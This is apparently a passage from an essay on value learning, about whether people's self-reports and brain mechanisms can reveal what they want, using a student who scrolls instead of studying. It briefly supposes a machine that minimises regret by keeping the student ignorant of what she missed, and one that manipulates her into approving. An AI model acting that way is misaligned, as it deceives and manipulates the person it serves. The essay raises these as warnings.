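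These theories can also lead people to get causes backwards. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, and students who saw the cold version mostly found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said these traits had made them like him less. A helper that believed them might look for a teacher with a different accent, when they needed a warmer one.

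Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most telling experiment. Women read a file about a woman applying to work at a crisis centre, then rated how much they liked her and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. Afterwards the readers said how much each fact had affected each rating. Other people who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would affect their own judgements.

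Nisbett and Wilson correlated both sets of answers with the real effects, on a scale from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfect disagreement). For intelligence, the readers' answers correlated with the real effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' guesses did so at 0.98. For liking, the readers' answers correlated at −0.31 with the real effects but at 0.89 with the outsiders' guesses. The readers' answers followed common sense even when it was wrong, as if the readers had no private information to draw on.

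But each of these correlations rests on only five facts and on averages over many readers, so some individuals could still have known quite well what had swayed them. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that their new data were unconvincing, given the cues that participants pick up about what an experimenter expects.

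*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper could compare the four pairs of stockings, find the last one finest and report this accurately, without knowing that it seemed finest because she came to it last. She also knew that she wanted good stockings. Similarly, the student may not know that she would have studied if her phone had been in the kitchen, but that is no reason to doubt her when she says she wants to pass.

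Some of the older research that Nisbett and Wilson review comes closer to wants and feelings. In one experiment, people with a phobia of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who believed the sounds were meaningless, but did not say they were less afraid. In another experiment, the psychologists Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions, and the writers' opinions shifted. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the writers gave their new opinions. They could report their current opinions but had not noticed the change.

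If the student says with regret at midnight that she wanted to study all along, she is reporting a memory of what she wanted at nine, and what she wants now may have distorted that memory. The same is true of anything she says tomorrow about what she wanted today.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The four pairs of stockings were identical, so no answer was better than another. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested people who had made a real choice. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photos of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photo they hadn't chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the count included swaps they only claimed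 afterwards to have noticed. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Some people explained their choice by a feature that only the face they hadn't chosen had. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say that dark hair was the reason for his choice. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example saying they had liked the smile when the face they were now looking at was solemn. Independent raters found people's explanations as detailed, emotional and confident when the faces had been swapped as when they hadn't.

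*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. One clear advantage is that an experimenter who has swapped a photograph can catch a particular person giving a false explanation, whereas the stocking survey could show only that position had affected the group.

People sometimes accept a reversal of their moral opinions, which ought to be harder to reverse than a slight preference between two strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden strip of paper then turned some of the statements into their opposites. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail ought to be forbidden now appeared to have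 agreed that it ought to be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two that had been reversed. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

People were more likely to correct a reversal if they had given the statement an extreme rating. Even so, they left nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings uncorrected, and people who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely than others to correct reversals. The experimenter may have made it harder to object by summing up each answer with a question such as "so you do agree that...?", though Hall and colleagues used these questions to make sure people understood what their rating implied.

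In these experiments, a swap counted as unnoticed unless the person mentioned it at the time or in the interview afterwards. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice more than they mention. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong photograph eight times. They mentioned 56% of these swaps at the time. Before they learned the purpose of the experiment, the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 brought up the wrong pictures. Later they looked at a sheet of every pair and picked out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time, with few false alarms.

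Ten people had not mentioned any of the swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with it and given reasons for the picture in front of them. Grassi and colleagues also found that people's pupils, which widen with surprise, widened at swaps whether or not people mentioned them.

It is not clear how far this explains the earlier results. When Grassi and colleagues used faces, with another 23 people, participants identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. A wrong picture on a screen looks like a computer error, whereas a wrong card in one's hand seems impossible, so people may doubt their memory instead. Also, the 41 people in the first experiment were trying to pick the photograph that had scored higher in a competition, so they were guessing other people's taste rather than stating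 their own preference. Still, Grassi and colleagues give good reason not to assume that people who say nothing have failed to notice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* also supports this. Adolescents in that study mentioned about 10% of swaps at once but more than half when questioned afterwards, although some of those later claims may have been hindsight.

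Better questions may also help people recognize what they chose. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that people noticed more often that their choice had been swapped when an interviewer guided them in describing how they had chosen. People can also make the opposite error and reject what they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), Vogel, Hall and colleagues found that people did this confidently with a face they had reached through a wrong action, and that it changed their later preferences.

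People in these experiments may well have had a preference when they chose, but they were bad at checking someone else's record of it. So if a machine shows the student a summary of what she wants and asks whether it is right, she may agree with a mistaken summary, give reasons for it, and come to prefer what it describes. The machine would learn more by asking her again from scratch and comparing the two answers.

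### Reporting what mattered

People do much better when they report how much they cared about each feature of their options, which is also what a learner most needs to know. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards people reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers fitted a model to their choices to work out how much weight they had actually given each one.

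In two experiments with homes, the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 for the average person. The correlation was 0.57 in another experiment, where people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44.

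The task was easy for about half of the participants who chose between homes, because they went by a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had weighed them finely or just counted the points in favour of each home. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

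Like Nisbett and Wilson, Morris and colleagues compared the choosers with outside observers, but they gave the observers more information. Each observer saw all of one chooser's choices, tried to work out that person's weights, and earned more money for a more accurate answer. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' 0.80 and 0.57. The choosers evidently knew something about themselves that an observer could not easily work out from their choices.

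This study and the experiment with the job applicant tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Someone who wants a large home looks for size and can remember doing so, whereas nobody decides to like an applicant more because they are about to meet her. Morris and colleagues add that earlier research on similar choices assumed that everybody weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of their participants did so, and researchers who fit the wrong model to a person's choices will underestimate the accuracy of that person's reports.

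The conditions favoured accurate self-reports, however. The tables named every attribute that could matter, whereas nobody gives the student at nine o'clock a list that includes "phone within reach". Morris and colleagues had also told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Accuracy still ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who scored high on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight were no more accurate than others. A learner therefore can't identify the reliable reporters by asking people how well they know themselves.

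### Predicting enjoyment

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert study how people predict their own feelings, which they call affective forecasting. The student knows that she wants to pass, but she might overestimate how bored she will be during an evening of studying, or how long the pleasure of passing will last.

One of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments included a small test of such predictions. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read versions that left out a passage about the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Leaving the passages out did not detectably change how strongly the scene affected readers. But students who had not read the passages predicted that including them would have made the scene more powerful, and 86% of those who had read the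 crib passage said that it had done so. In another experiment, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, though 55% said that it had lowered at least one of them.

The students were wrong only about the effect of one detail, and they may have known very well how the scene or the film affected them overall. But a helper often needs to know about details. If it asks the student whether she would enjoy studying more in the library, it is asking her to predict the effect of one detail.

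A helper can check a person's forecasts of what she will enjoy by asking her before an evening of studying how much she expects to enjoy it, then asking afterward how much she did. Her explanation of why she picked up the phone is harder to check because that takes an experiment, such as moving the phone and seeing what she does. But even a perfect forecast would only show what she will enjoy, which may differ from what she wants, since she may want to pass an exam that she hates preparing for.

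### Observing oneself or interpreting oneself

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds. According to interpretive theories, such as the one Peter Carruthers defends in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), a person learns what she thinks and wants much as she learns what other people think and want, by interpreting evidence. She has more evidence about herself, including what she says to herself silently, but she doesn't notice that she is interpreting it, and it seems to her that she simply knows. This would explain why people sound so sure of their reasons for choosing a photograph they did not choose.

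Other philosophers think people have direct access to only some of their mental states. The student could then be directly aware of wanting to study but have no access to whatever set off her scrolling. This is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's position. They deny that people observe the processes behind their judgements, and they quote earlier psychologists who held that people are conscious of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. A preference could be one of those results.

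Morris and colleagues think direct access is the most likely explanation of the choosers' advantage over observers, but not the only possible one. A chooser may know from experience that she hates small homes, and infer that size must have mattered to her. If choosers relied on such inferences, those with more experience of choosing homes should have been more accurate, but they weren't. Morris and colleagues suggest a stricter test in which researchers alter people's choices with a subtle visual cue whose effect people would not expect, and see whether they can report the change.

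The dispute affects how much the student's report can tell a learner beyond what her behaviour shows. If she learns what she wants partly by watching herself, then after a year of evenings spent scrolling she may conclude that she doesn't care much about her degree. A learner that treated this conclusion as independent evidence would count those evenings twice. If it defined her reward by her self-model, it would make the same mistake and couldn't detect it.

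### Error and insincerity

The student may also know what she wants and say something else. People tend to give survey answers that make a good impression, which researchers call social desirability bias, and this could explain some of what she says about wanting more self-control. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wants under social pressure. If the student's parents pay for her degree, she may tell them she loves it and not mention that she wants to leave.

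A learner has to treat error and insincerity differently. A promise of secrecy might persuade the student to admit that she wants to leave, but only if she already knows she does. Careful questions about how she felt in last week's lectures might help her realise it, but if she is hiding the wish, she can hide it in her answers too.

It is often hard to tell from an experiment which of the two is happening. The people in Grassi and colleagues' experiment who knowingly gave reasons for the wrong picture were going along with what they thought the experimenter wanted rather than misjudging themselves, much as the dinner guest took the medium apple out of politeness.

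In research that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants always denied that the others had influenced them. Shame could explain the denial, but people who had only heard the experiments described, and so had nothing to be ashamed of, also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. This suggests that at least some of the participants didn't know they had been influenced.

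People can also come to believe what they first said insincerely. Someone who has told her family for years that she loves her subject may become convinced that she does, and she would then say the same thing even if promised secrecy. The people who decide what a machine should learn are also under social pressure. If each member of a committee endorses an aim because he thinks the others expect it, a machine could learn that aim perfectly and still give none of them what they want.

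### Which reports to rely on

The evidence best supports relying on the student's report of how much each feature mattered in a specific choice, provided that she has just made the choice, could compare the options, and has no reason to hide the answer. The learner should give little weight to her explanation of what prompted a choice unless it matches a common-sense guess, in which case asking her adds little. It should also give little weight to her agreement with a record of what she supposedly said before, and it should test her predictions of what she will enjoy before acting on them.

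Her statement that she would rather study than scroll is harder to assess. It describes what she wants, not why she acted, so the evidence about stockings and job applicants doesn't count against it. But the evidence about homes and films doesn't support it either. Morris and colleagues counted a report as accurate if it matched the weights they had inferred from the person's choices, assuming that people tend to choose what they value more. That assumption is reasonable for someone comparing homes to rent. But the student's report contradicts her choices, so the same method would count it as inaccurate, even if she is right about what she wants and doesn't act on it in the evenings.

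## Would the inner workings of the mind settle the question?

A complete description of the student's brain would rule out many accounts of what she wants that are consistent with her behaviour, but somebody would still have to decide which brain processes express her preferences. Examining her brain is a natural next step because what she says contradicts what she does, and a learner cannot use either to check the other.

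Two things can behave identically and work differently. One calculator might multiply 7 by 8 by adding up eight sevens, while another looks up 56 in a stored table. For most purposes, the difference doesn't matter. But suppose two students both scroll on their phones until midnight, and would act alike in any situation anyone could arrange. One compares her phone with the chapter she could be reading and chooses the phone. The other decides to read the chapter, but the buzz of the phone has already set her hand moving, and her decision has no effect. Someone who thinks a preference is a pattern in choices has to say that the two students have the same preferences, while a mentalist can say that they don't.

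Computer scientists often treat two algorithms as the same if they give the same output for every input. Armstrong drops this principle in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* (2018) and asks what an observer could learn about a person from her code, a diagram of her parts or a brain scan. He gives one reason to distrust the principle: an algorithm could in theory contain an entire world that never affected its output, and that world would count as irrelevant under the principle.

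### An agent swayed by a random number

Armstrong's example is the anchoring bias, the tendency to be influenced by a number that one happens to have just seen. Suppose a shopper watches a wheel stop at a random number, i, and then says how much she would pay for a box of chocolates. Her valuation of the chocolates, V, doesn't depend on the wheel. It is the average of three numbers, which stand for how much she needs them, how she feels when she sees them, and how they compare with similar objects. The wheel then gets a quarter of the weight in her answer:

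price = ¾V + ¼i

If the three numbers are 10, 30 and 20, V is 20. She offers £17 when the wheel stops at 8 and £35 when it stops at 80.

Almost everyone would call the difference a mistake, but her prices alone don't show that it is one. She may enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has just heard. Armstrong compares anchoring with taste. One person might offer £1 or £3 for a chocolate bar depending on whether it contains nuts, and another might offer £1 or £3 depending on the spin of a wheel. Nobody calls the liking for nuts a bias, although both people's offers vary in the same way.

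The inner workings of the shopper's mind might help to decide. Armstrong considers several designs that produce the same prices, and the table shows two such designs for a wheel that stops at 80. In both, the shopper multiplies each of her three numbers by three quarters, adds 60 to one of them because of the wheel, and takes the average.

| Where the wheel acts | Need | Feeling | Similar objects | Price |
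|---|---|---|---|---|
| On need | 67.5 | 22.5 | 15 | £35 |
| On feeling | 7.5 | 82.5 | 15 | £35 |

Armstrong argues that if the wheel changes her estimate of how much chocolate she needs, its influence looks like an error, because a random number has no bearing on that need. The case is less clear if the wheel changes her feelings, because what a person has just heard can reasonably affect how she feels, as a scream would. This design therefore gives weak support to the idea that she enjoys matching the wheel.

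The argument depends on the labels, since swapping "need" and "feeling" would reverse the conclusion without changing anything in the shopper. Armstrong answers that an observer should label each part by what it does at other times. For example, a part that always retrieves memories of similar objects would be labelled as the one that makes comparisons. A reader objected that the difference is then not hidden, because anyone who tried enough different inputs could detect it from outside. Armstrong replied that his example is unusually tidy. In a messier mind the difference would be much harder to detect, and a machine that has seen only some of a person's behaviour could learn more with a brain scan than without one.

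Even with the right labels, the observer has to assume that when something influences a part of the mind it is irrelevant to, the influence belongs to the planner and not to the reward function. Armstrong says his impossibility result still applies, with algorithms in place of planners. He also admits that he has no principled reason for the assumption, except that it gives the right answer in this case.

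### Reward as the agent's picture of itself

The shopper's view of herself may be a better reason to call the shift a bias. In a second post, also called *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, Armstrong gives the agent a self-model, which it uses to make long-term decisions. On Monday the shopper predicts her Tuesday offer. Her prediction includes V but not the wheel, so she expects to offer £20. On Tuesday the wheel stops at 80 and she offers £35. If her reward is the one she models herself as having, as Armstrong proposes, the chocolates are worth £20 to her and the other £15 is a bias.

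Armstrong then strengthens the example by supposing that the shopper sometimes knows how the wheel affects her, and can cover it in advance so that her later self won't see the number. She covers it whenever she knows about the effect, but not otherwise. Armstrong thinks it very reasonable to say that she opposes the effect, as Beth opposed her weakness by walking the long way round to the café. If the shopper learned that nuts raised her offers, though, she probably wouldn't hide the list of ingredients from herself.

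The proposal needs the normative assumption that when a person's self-model and her behaviour disagree, the self-model describes her reward and the behaviour contains the error. Another theorist could treat the self-model as a mistaken forecast. On that view, the shopper expected to offer £20, offered £35, and so learned something about herself. The covered wheel doesn't refute this theorist either, because an anti-rational shopper who loved the wheel would also cover it.

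A person's self-model can omit something because she rejects it or because she has never noticed it, and the definition treats both omissions alike. Suppose the student doesn't realize how much she depends on her flatmate's company, and plans to move somewhere quieter to study. If she keeps finding excuses to stay, a learner that relied on her self-model would class her attachment as a bias and help her move out. Turchin and Denkenberger's complaint that few people have a complete model of their own values applies to many ordinary attachments like this one.

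Self-models can also be flattering. The student may see herself as someone who loves her subject because her parents have always said so, or because she would be ashamed to be lazy. Nisbett and Wilson's participants used common-sense theories to explain their choices, and people may well use similar theories to fill in their picture of what they value. A machine that defined the student's reward by her self-model would have to treat the whole model as correct, including any parts that merely flatter her.

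A reader of Armstrong's post raised a further problem by describing a philosopher who uses heroin. The drug feels the same to him each time, but as he reads, reflects and looks at brain scans, he keeps changing his mind about whether it satisfies his real preferences. He can't say with confidence which of his drives are biases, because he never knows whether he has finished changing his mind. Armstrong agreed that there may be no fact about this in principle, but thought that people can make good judgements in practice.

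### Regret as evidence of reward

Armstrong's earlier *Normative assumptions* (2017) works out what a learner gains by trusting regret. In its example, a man has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. He says he is happy with his gift when he gets the sword and unhappy when he gets the iPhone.

Armstrong gives the man a reward function with four unknown numbers, any of which can be negative:

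- α is how much more he values the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much he gains from saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever he received.
- γ is what he gains in addition by saying it after getting the sword.
- δ is what he gains in addition by saying it after getting the iPhone.

At this stage his words are only actions, like pressing a button. If he is fully rational, he says "happy" after the sword because β + γ is at least zero, and "unhappy" after the iPhone because β + δ is at most zero. Neither condition involves α. Chance picks the gift, so his behaviour reveals only which words he likes to say, and he might still prefer the iPhone by any amount.

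If regret is assumed to be honest, the man's complaint about the iPhone is true, so α cannot be negative. He might still not be rational, because an anti-rational man could want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail whenever he tried to lie. Armstrong therefore lets the man act to raise or lower his chance of getting the sword. If he repeatedly tries to get it and then says he is pleased to have it, the simplest explanation is that he is rational, because any other planner would have to get some kinds of decision right and others wrong. Simplicity therefore helps the learner infer what he wants once it assumes that regret is honest, although it was no help with behaviour alone.

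Armstrong points out that this assumption is too simple. The man may not be sincere, for example if he is talking to a beloved but formal relative who has just given him the iPhone. A learner would need to know when regret is sincere, and a complicated rule about this would make it hard again to tell values from biases and noise. Armstrong suggests asking people whether regret in a given situation is likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. Asking people helps only if their answers are correct, which is another normative assumption. To recognise genuine regret in a brain scan, researchers would first need examples they knew were genuine. A follow-up post, also called *Normative assumptions*, asks why a learner should rely on regret alone and not on other things people say.

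Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a disorder that makes someone regret every choice. Healthy people experience a milder form of this. The student may regret scrolling on Monday, then study on Tuesday evening and regret missing her friends' news. Her two regrets imply opposite rankings of studying and scrolling. A learner could use the stronger regret if it assumed that stronger regret is more accurate.

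Armstrong also warns against building a machine that simply minimises regret, because it could do so by making sure the student never learns what she has missed.

### The same program with different ends

Both of Armstrong's proposals use facts about a person's inner workings to work out which outcomes she wants. But Skalse (2018) argues in *Two agents can have the same source code* that even a perfect copy of her program might not be enough. Skalse takes a utility function to be a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, and counts an agent as optimising that function if it pushes the world towards states with higher numbers. In his example, two copies of a program designed to gain resources run in the same world. Each copy pushes towards states in which it has the resources itself, so the two have different utility functions even though their code is identical.

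This is because the goal refers to whoever has it. One reader said that the program contains a term like "me", so it doesn't assign numbers to states of the world until someone specifies which agent is running it. Another reader described two clones, Alice and Bob, who fight over dollars because each wants them in their own wallet.

Suppose the student had a twin whose brain matched hers exactly, and both wanted the last open place on a course. Scans of their brains would look the same, yet the student would rank her own success first and her twin would rank it last.

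Readers disagreed about how widely this applies. One thought it applies to almost any agent, because two identical worms in different places also push the world toward different outcomes. Another replied that, by Skalse's definitions, the worms have the same utility function and only take different actions. A third suggested that very intelligent copies would avoid the conflict by agreeing in advance to serve a weighted mixture of their interests. Skalse replied that any agents with different preferences can have reasons to cooperate. Someone trying to help the student can easily solve the problem, since whoever scans her brain knows whose brain it is. But her ranking of outcomes still depends on that fact, which is about the world outside her head.

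### Three systems that value actions

Neuroscientists have proposed brain systems that may correspond to the parts Armstrong drew as boxes. In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser summarises a theory that at least three brain systems calculate values for a person's options and that all of them contribute to her choice.

The model-based system learns how the world works and uses this knowledge to plan, looking ahead to compare the results of different actions. Planning is flexible but takes a lot of computation. The model-free system only stores how well each action has turned out in the past. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* compares this to a look-up table, which is quick to use but inflexible. The Pavlovian system has built-in tendencies to approach pleasant things and avoid unpleasant ones.

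Muehlhauser takes his examples from a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. An animal learns to press a lever for cheese, then learns that the cheese has been poisoned. The model-based system can take this into account at once. The model-free system stores a value for pressing the lever but nothing about cheese, so it continues to favour pressing. The Pavlovian system can fail too. If an experimenter makes food move away when an animal approaches and come closer when it retreats, the animal still can't help approaching.

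The student's evening could involve all of these systems. When she plans ahead, she ranks studying first. But picking up her phone has been rewarding on hundreds of earlier evenings, and her textbook makes her uneasy, so she avoids it.

Muehlhauser suggests that people may have a "hidden" utility function in the model-based system, which would show in their behaviour if the other two systems didn't also influence their choices. He thinks that on reflection he might accept the model-based system's preferences as his values and reject what the other two produce. He doesn't claim to know this, since nobody had established how the systems combine or whether the model-based one uses anything like a coherent utility function. He also reports a warning from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distrusted such a convenient answer and expected somebody to object that "Love and friendship were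 actually in the other two!"

Some of Muehlhauser's readers recognised the danger in themselves. One feared that his ethical inhibitions came entirely from the simpler systems. Another said that the part of his mind that does arithmetic would kill a million people to save a million and ten, and that what held him back felt more like avoiding something unpleasant. This introspection is weak evidence, as he admitted, but it is a reason to find out what the simpler systems contribute before discarding them.

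Another reader asked where the model-based system gets its goals. The student can look ahead and predict that studying leads to a pass and scrolling leads to a fail, but that prediction doesn't make her prefer the pass. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares a model-based learner to an agent with desires plus a little demon that manipulates them. If something similar is true of people, the model-based system's goals come from outside it, and Muehlhauser's hidden utility function would depend on processes that he proposes to reject.

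Later research supports parts of this picture and casts doubt on others. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) describes distinct but interacting circuits for the two kinds of control, with planning dependent on the prefrontal cortex and its connections to the caudate nucleus, and habits on a loop that includes the putamen. But Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven data sets from 594 people who had learned from rewards, and found that fast working memory and a slower, habit-like process best explained their learning. Neither process worked like the standard algorithms of reinforcement learning. If the habit-like process links situations to actions without storing values, the student's habit of reaching for her phone doesn't involve ranking the phone above anything else. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation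 and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026), by contrast, simulates habits and Pavlovian effects in one model. Researchers therefore still disagree about how many systems there are and which of them assign values.

### Wanting without liking

Even a person's attraction to something she enjoys may involve processes that can occur separately. In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* explains why that theory fitted badly with addiction. Drugs can make the dopamine system more sensitive, so if the theory were right, addicts would enjoy their drugs more and might be content with less, but this is not what happens.

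The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues tested the theory by separating an animal's pleasure in a taste from its motivation to get it. They put a taste directly into the animal's mouth and recorded the movements of its face and mouth. Measuring how much a rat eats wouldn't separate the two, because the rat has to approach the food before it can enjoy it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that damaging the dopamine system or blocking dopamine receptors changes how much animals choose to eat, but may not change these reactions. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and eat more of it, also without reliably changing how much they appear to like it.

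Other chemicals do affect liking. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* describes experiments in which morphine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a brain region, produced more positive reactions to tastes. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that the circuits for liking are small and fragile, while those for wanting are large and robust, and that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

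Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson use the word "wanting" in two senses. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that wanting without quotation marks is an ordinary desire with a goal that a person can state, such as the student's desire to pass. With quotation marks, it is an urge that a cue triggers, and its strength depends on what the person has learned to associate with the cue and on the current state of her dopamine system. A buzzing phone could trigger a strong urge of this kind in the student even if she no longer enjoys what she finds on it.

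If so, her brain would contain a stated desire to study, a "wanting" for her phone, and not much liking for either. One of Muehlhauser's readers imagined a similar case in which Kelly can't stop thinking about pickle milkshakes but would find one disgusting. A helper could warn her, let her try one, or look for a drink she would enjoy more. It could also change her taste if it had the means, or remove the craving. The helper couldn't work out which of these she would prefer just from knowing exactly how her craving and disgust work.

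The experiments measure facial reactions rather than felt pleasure. Rats without a working forebrain and infants born without one also make these expressions when they taste something sweet, so the reactions may occur without conscious feeling. Someone who thinks preferences depend on felt experience would need other evidence.

Edmund Rolls questions so sharp a division, calling it an "apparent dissociation" in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025). In his theory, genes or learning specify a goal, and that same specification makes an animal both work for the goal and feel emotion on getting it. What a person enjoys getting would then normally be good evidence of what she was working for, though Rolls accepts that learned cues can drive approach behavior and contribute to addiction.

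### A mind of many predictors

These accounts all treat valuing as separate from believing. Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) offers a model in which the two are hard to separate. It starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. Kulveit guesses that many subprograms each track something, such as hunger or social status, "predict" a desirable level of it, and signal an error when the actual level differs. The error creates a need to act, as when a hungry person eats and the error goes away.

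On this model, a prediction can work like a goal. Someone whose brain strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about, because making the prediction come true also reduces the error. If the student fails exam after exam, an observer could say that she expects to fail or that she aims to fail, and the model gives no clear way to choose between these descriptions.

The person's decisions come from interactions among the subprograms, so they need not follow any single ranking. Kulveit thinks that consciousness has access to only a small part of this activity, and that much of what the conscious self does is deal with other people and justify the person's behaviour to them. He fears that a machine that learned only from the conscious self would mostly learn the norms of the student's society.

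He lists four things that a machine could align with.

| Target | What the machine would do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The mind's output, without questions | Learn from what the student does or approves of | Only the outcome of her inner conflict counts, and a powerful machine might manipulate her into approving |
| The mind's output, with questions | Ask her, and learn from her answers | Carefully chosen questions can give one part of her more influence than another |
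| The whole mind | Model all the parts and how they settle their disagreements | With more computing power, some parts may grow stronger than others and change the result |
| Whatever she wants it to do | Try to find this out and do it | The machine may settle on one part of her, and there may be several parts on which it could settle |

Kulveit calls the model a best guess and says he has no formal training in neuroscience. One reader, who found the four options confusing, also argued that predictive processing adds little, since predictive processing agents have no trouble pursuing goals and inferring values is difficult in ordinary decision theory too. The same reader thought it would be good news if a mind were a collection of agents with their own utility functions, because a machine would only have to find a fair division between them. But a list of the student's subprograms would not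 show how to divide fairly between her curiosity about her friends and her ambition to pass.

### What brain recordings can show

Researchers can already use brain recordings to investigate which kind of process controls an action. To do this they need a test that separates planned actions from habits. Usually they make a reward worthless and see whether the action continues. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a liquid food, then had 45 minutes before the test to fill up on either that flavour or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, so the food's current value still guided their actions. A mouse acting from habit would have pressed just as much.

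*Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* applies a similar test to people in a brain scanner. They swiped a trackball left or right to collect equally valuable gold and silver coins, which went into separate virtual piggy banks. Then the researchers told them that one piggy bank was full, so more coins of that kind were useless, and let them choose which way to swipe. Patterns of activity in the posterior putamen, a region deep in the brain, distinguished goal-directed from habitual control.

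A scan of this kind might one day provide evidence that the student reaches for her phone out of habit, which her behaviour on an ordinary evening doesn't show. But it would not measure what she values directly, because researchers use the behavioural test to label the scans, and errors in the test become errors in the labels. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that experimenters wrongly class planned actions as habits when they fail to make a reward properly worthless, since a person who continues to collect the coins may still want them.

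An action can also involve both habit and planning. *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain* (2025) notes that habitual and planned processes can be present at the same time, and that researchers are still studying how they interact. A choice between two kinds of coin of equal value is also very different from a choice between a degree and an evening with friends. Being able to distinguish habit from planning in the first case doesn't mean being able to tell how a person ranks the outcomes in the second.

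A recording that turned silent speech into text would give a learner the student's private thoughts in her own words. It could include things she might never say aloud, such as "ten more minutes" or "I hate this subject". This could remove some of the insincerity that distorts her answers to other people, but not her mistakes about herself.

### Are some states preferences whatever anyone assumes?

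Dietrich and List compared preferences with electrons, which exist whatever physicists assume about them. A realist of this kind can object to how Armstrong sets up the problem. He treats a normative assumption as part of the definition of a person's reward, not as a way of discovering it. One reader of *Normative assumptions* pointed out that this seems to presuppose that there is no independent fact to discover. The realist thinks there is such a fact. Like other functionalists, she counts a state as a preference if it plays the right role, which includes combining with beliefs to produce action. She thinks this is what the word means, just as moving fluid is part of what "pump" means.

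This reply rules out some of the stranger accounts of the student's evening. Suppose the state described as hatred of scrolling in the anti-rational account draws her to the phone, makes her search for it when her flatmate hides it, and leaves her satisfied when she finds it. Then it does everything that wanting does, and calling it hatred only changes its name. The indifferent account also fails if her brain compares the options before she acts and the comparison affects what she does. So if the realist is right about what the word means, looking inside the brain can exclude accounts that behaviour alone couldn't.

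Inner facts can also reveal some errors by the mind's own standard. When the animal presses the lever for poisoned cheese, it acts on a stored value that is out of date, and it would be perverse to say it prefers poison. An observer can say this without a theory of what is good for animals, as long as she accepts that the stored value is supposed to track what the lever now brings.

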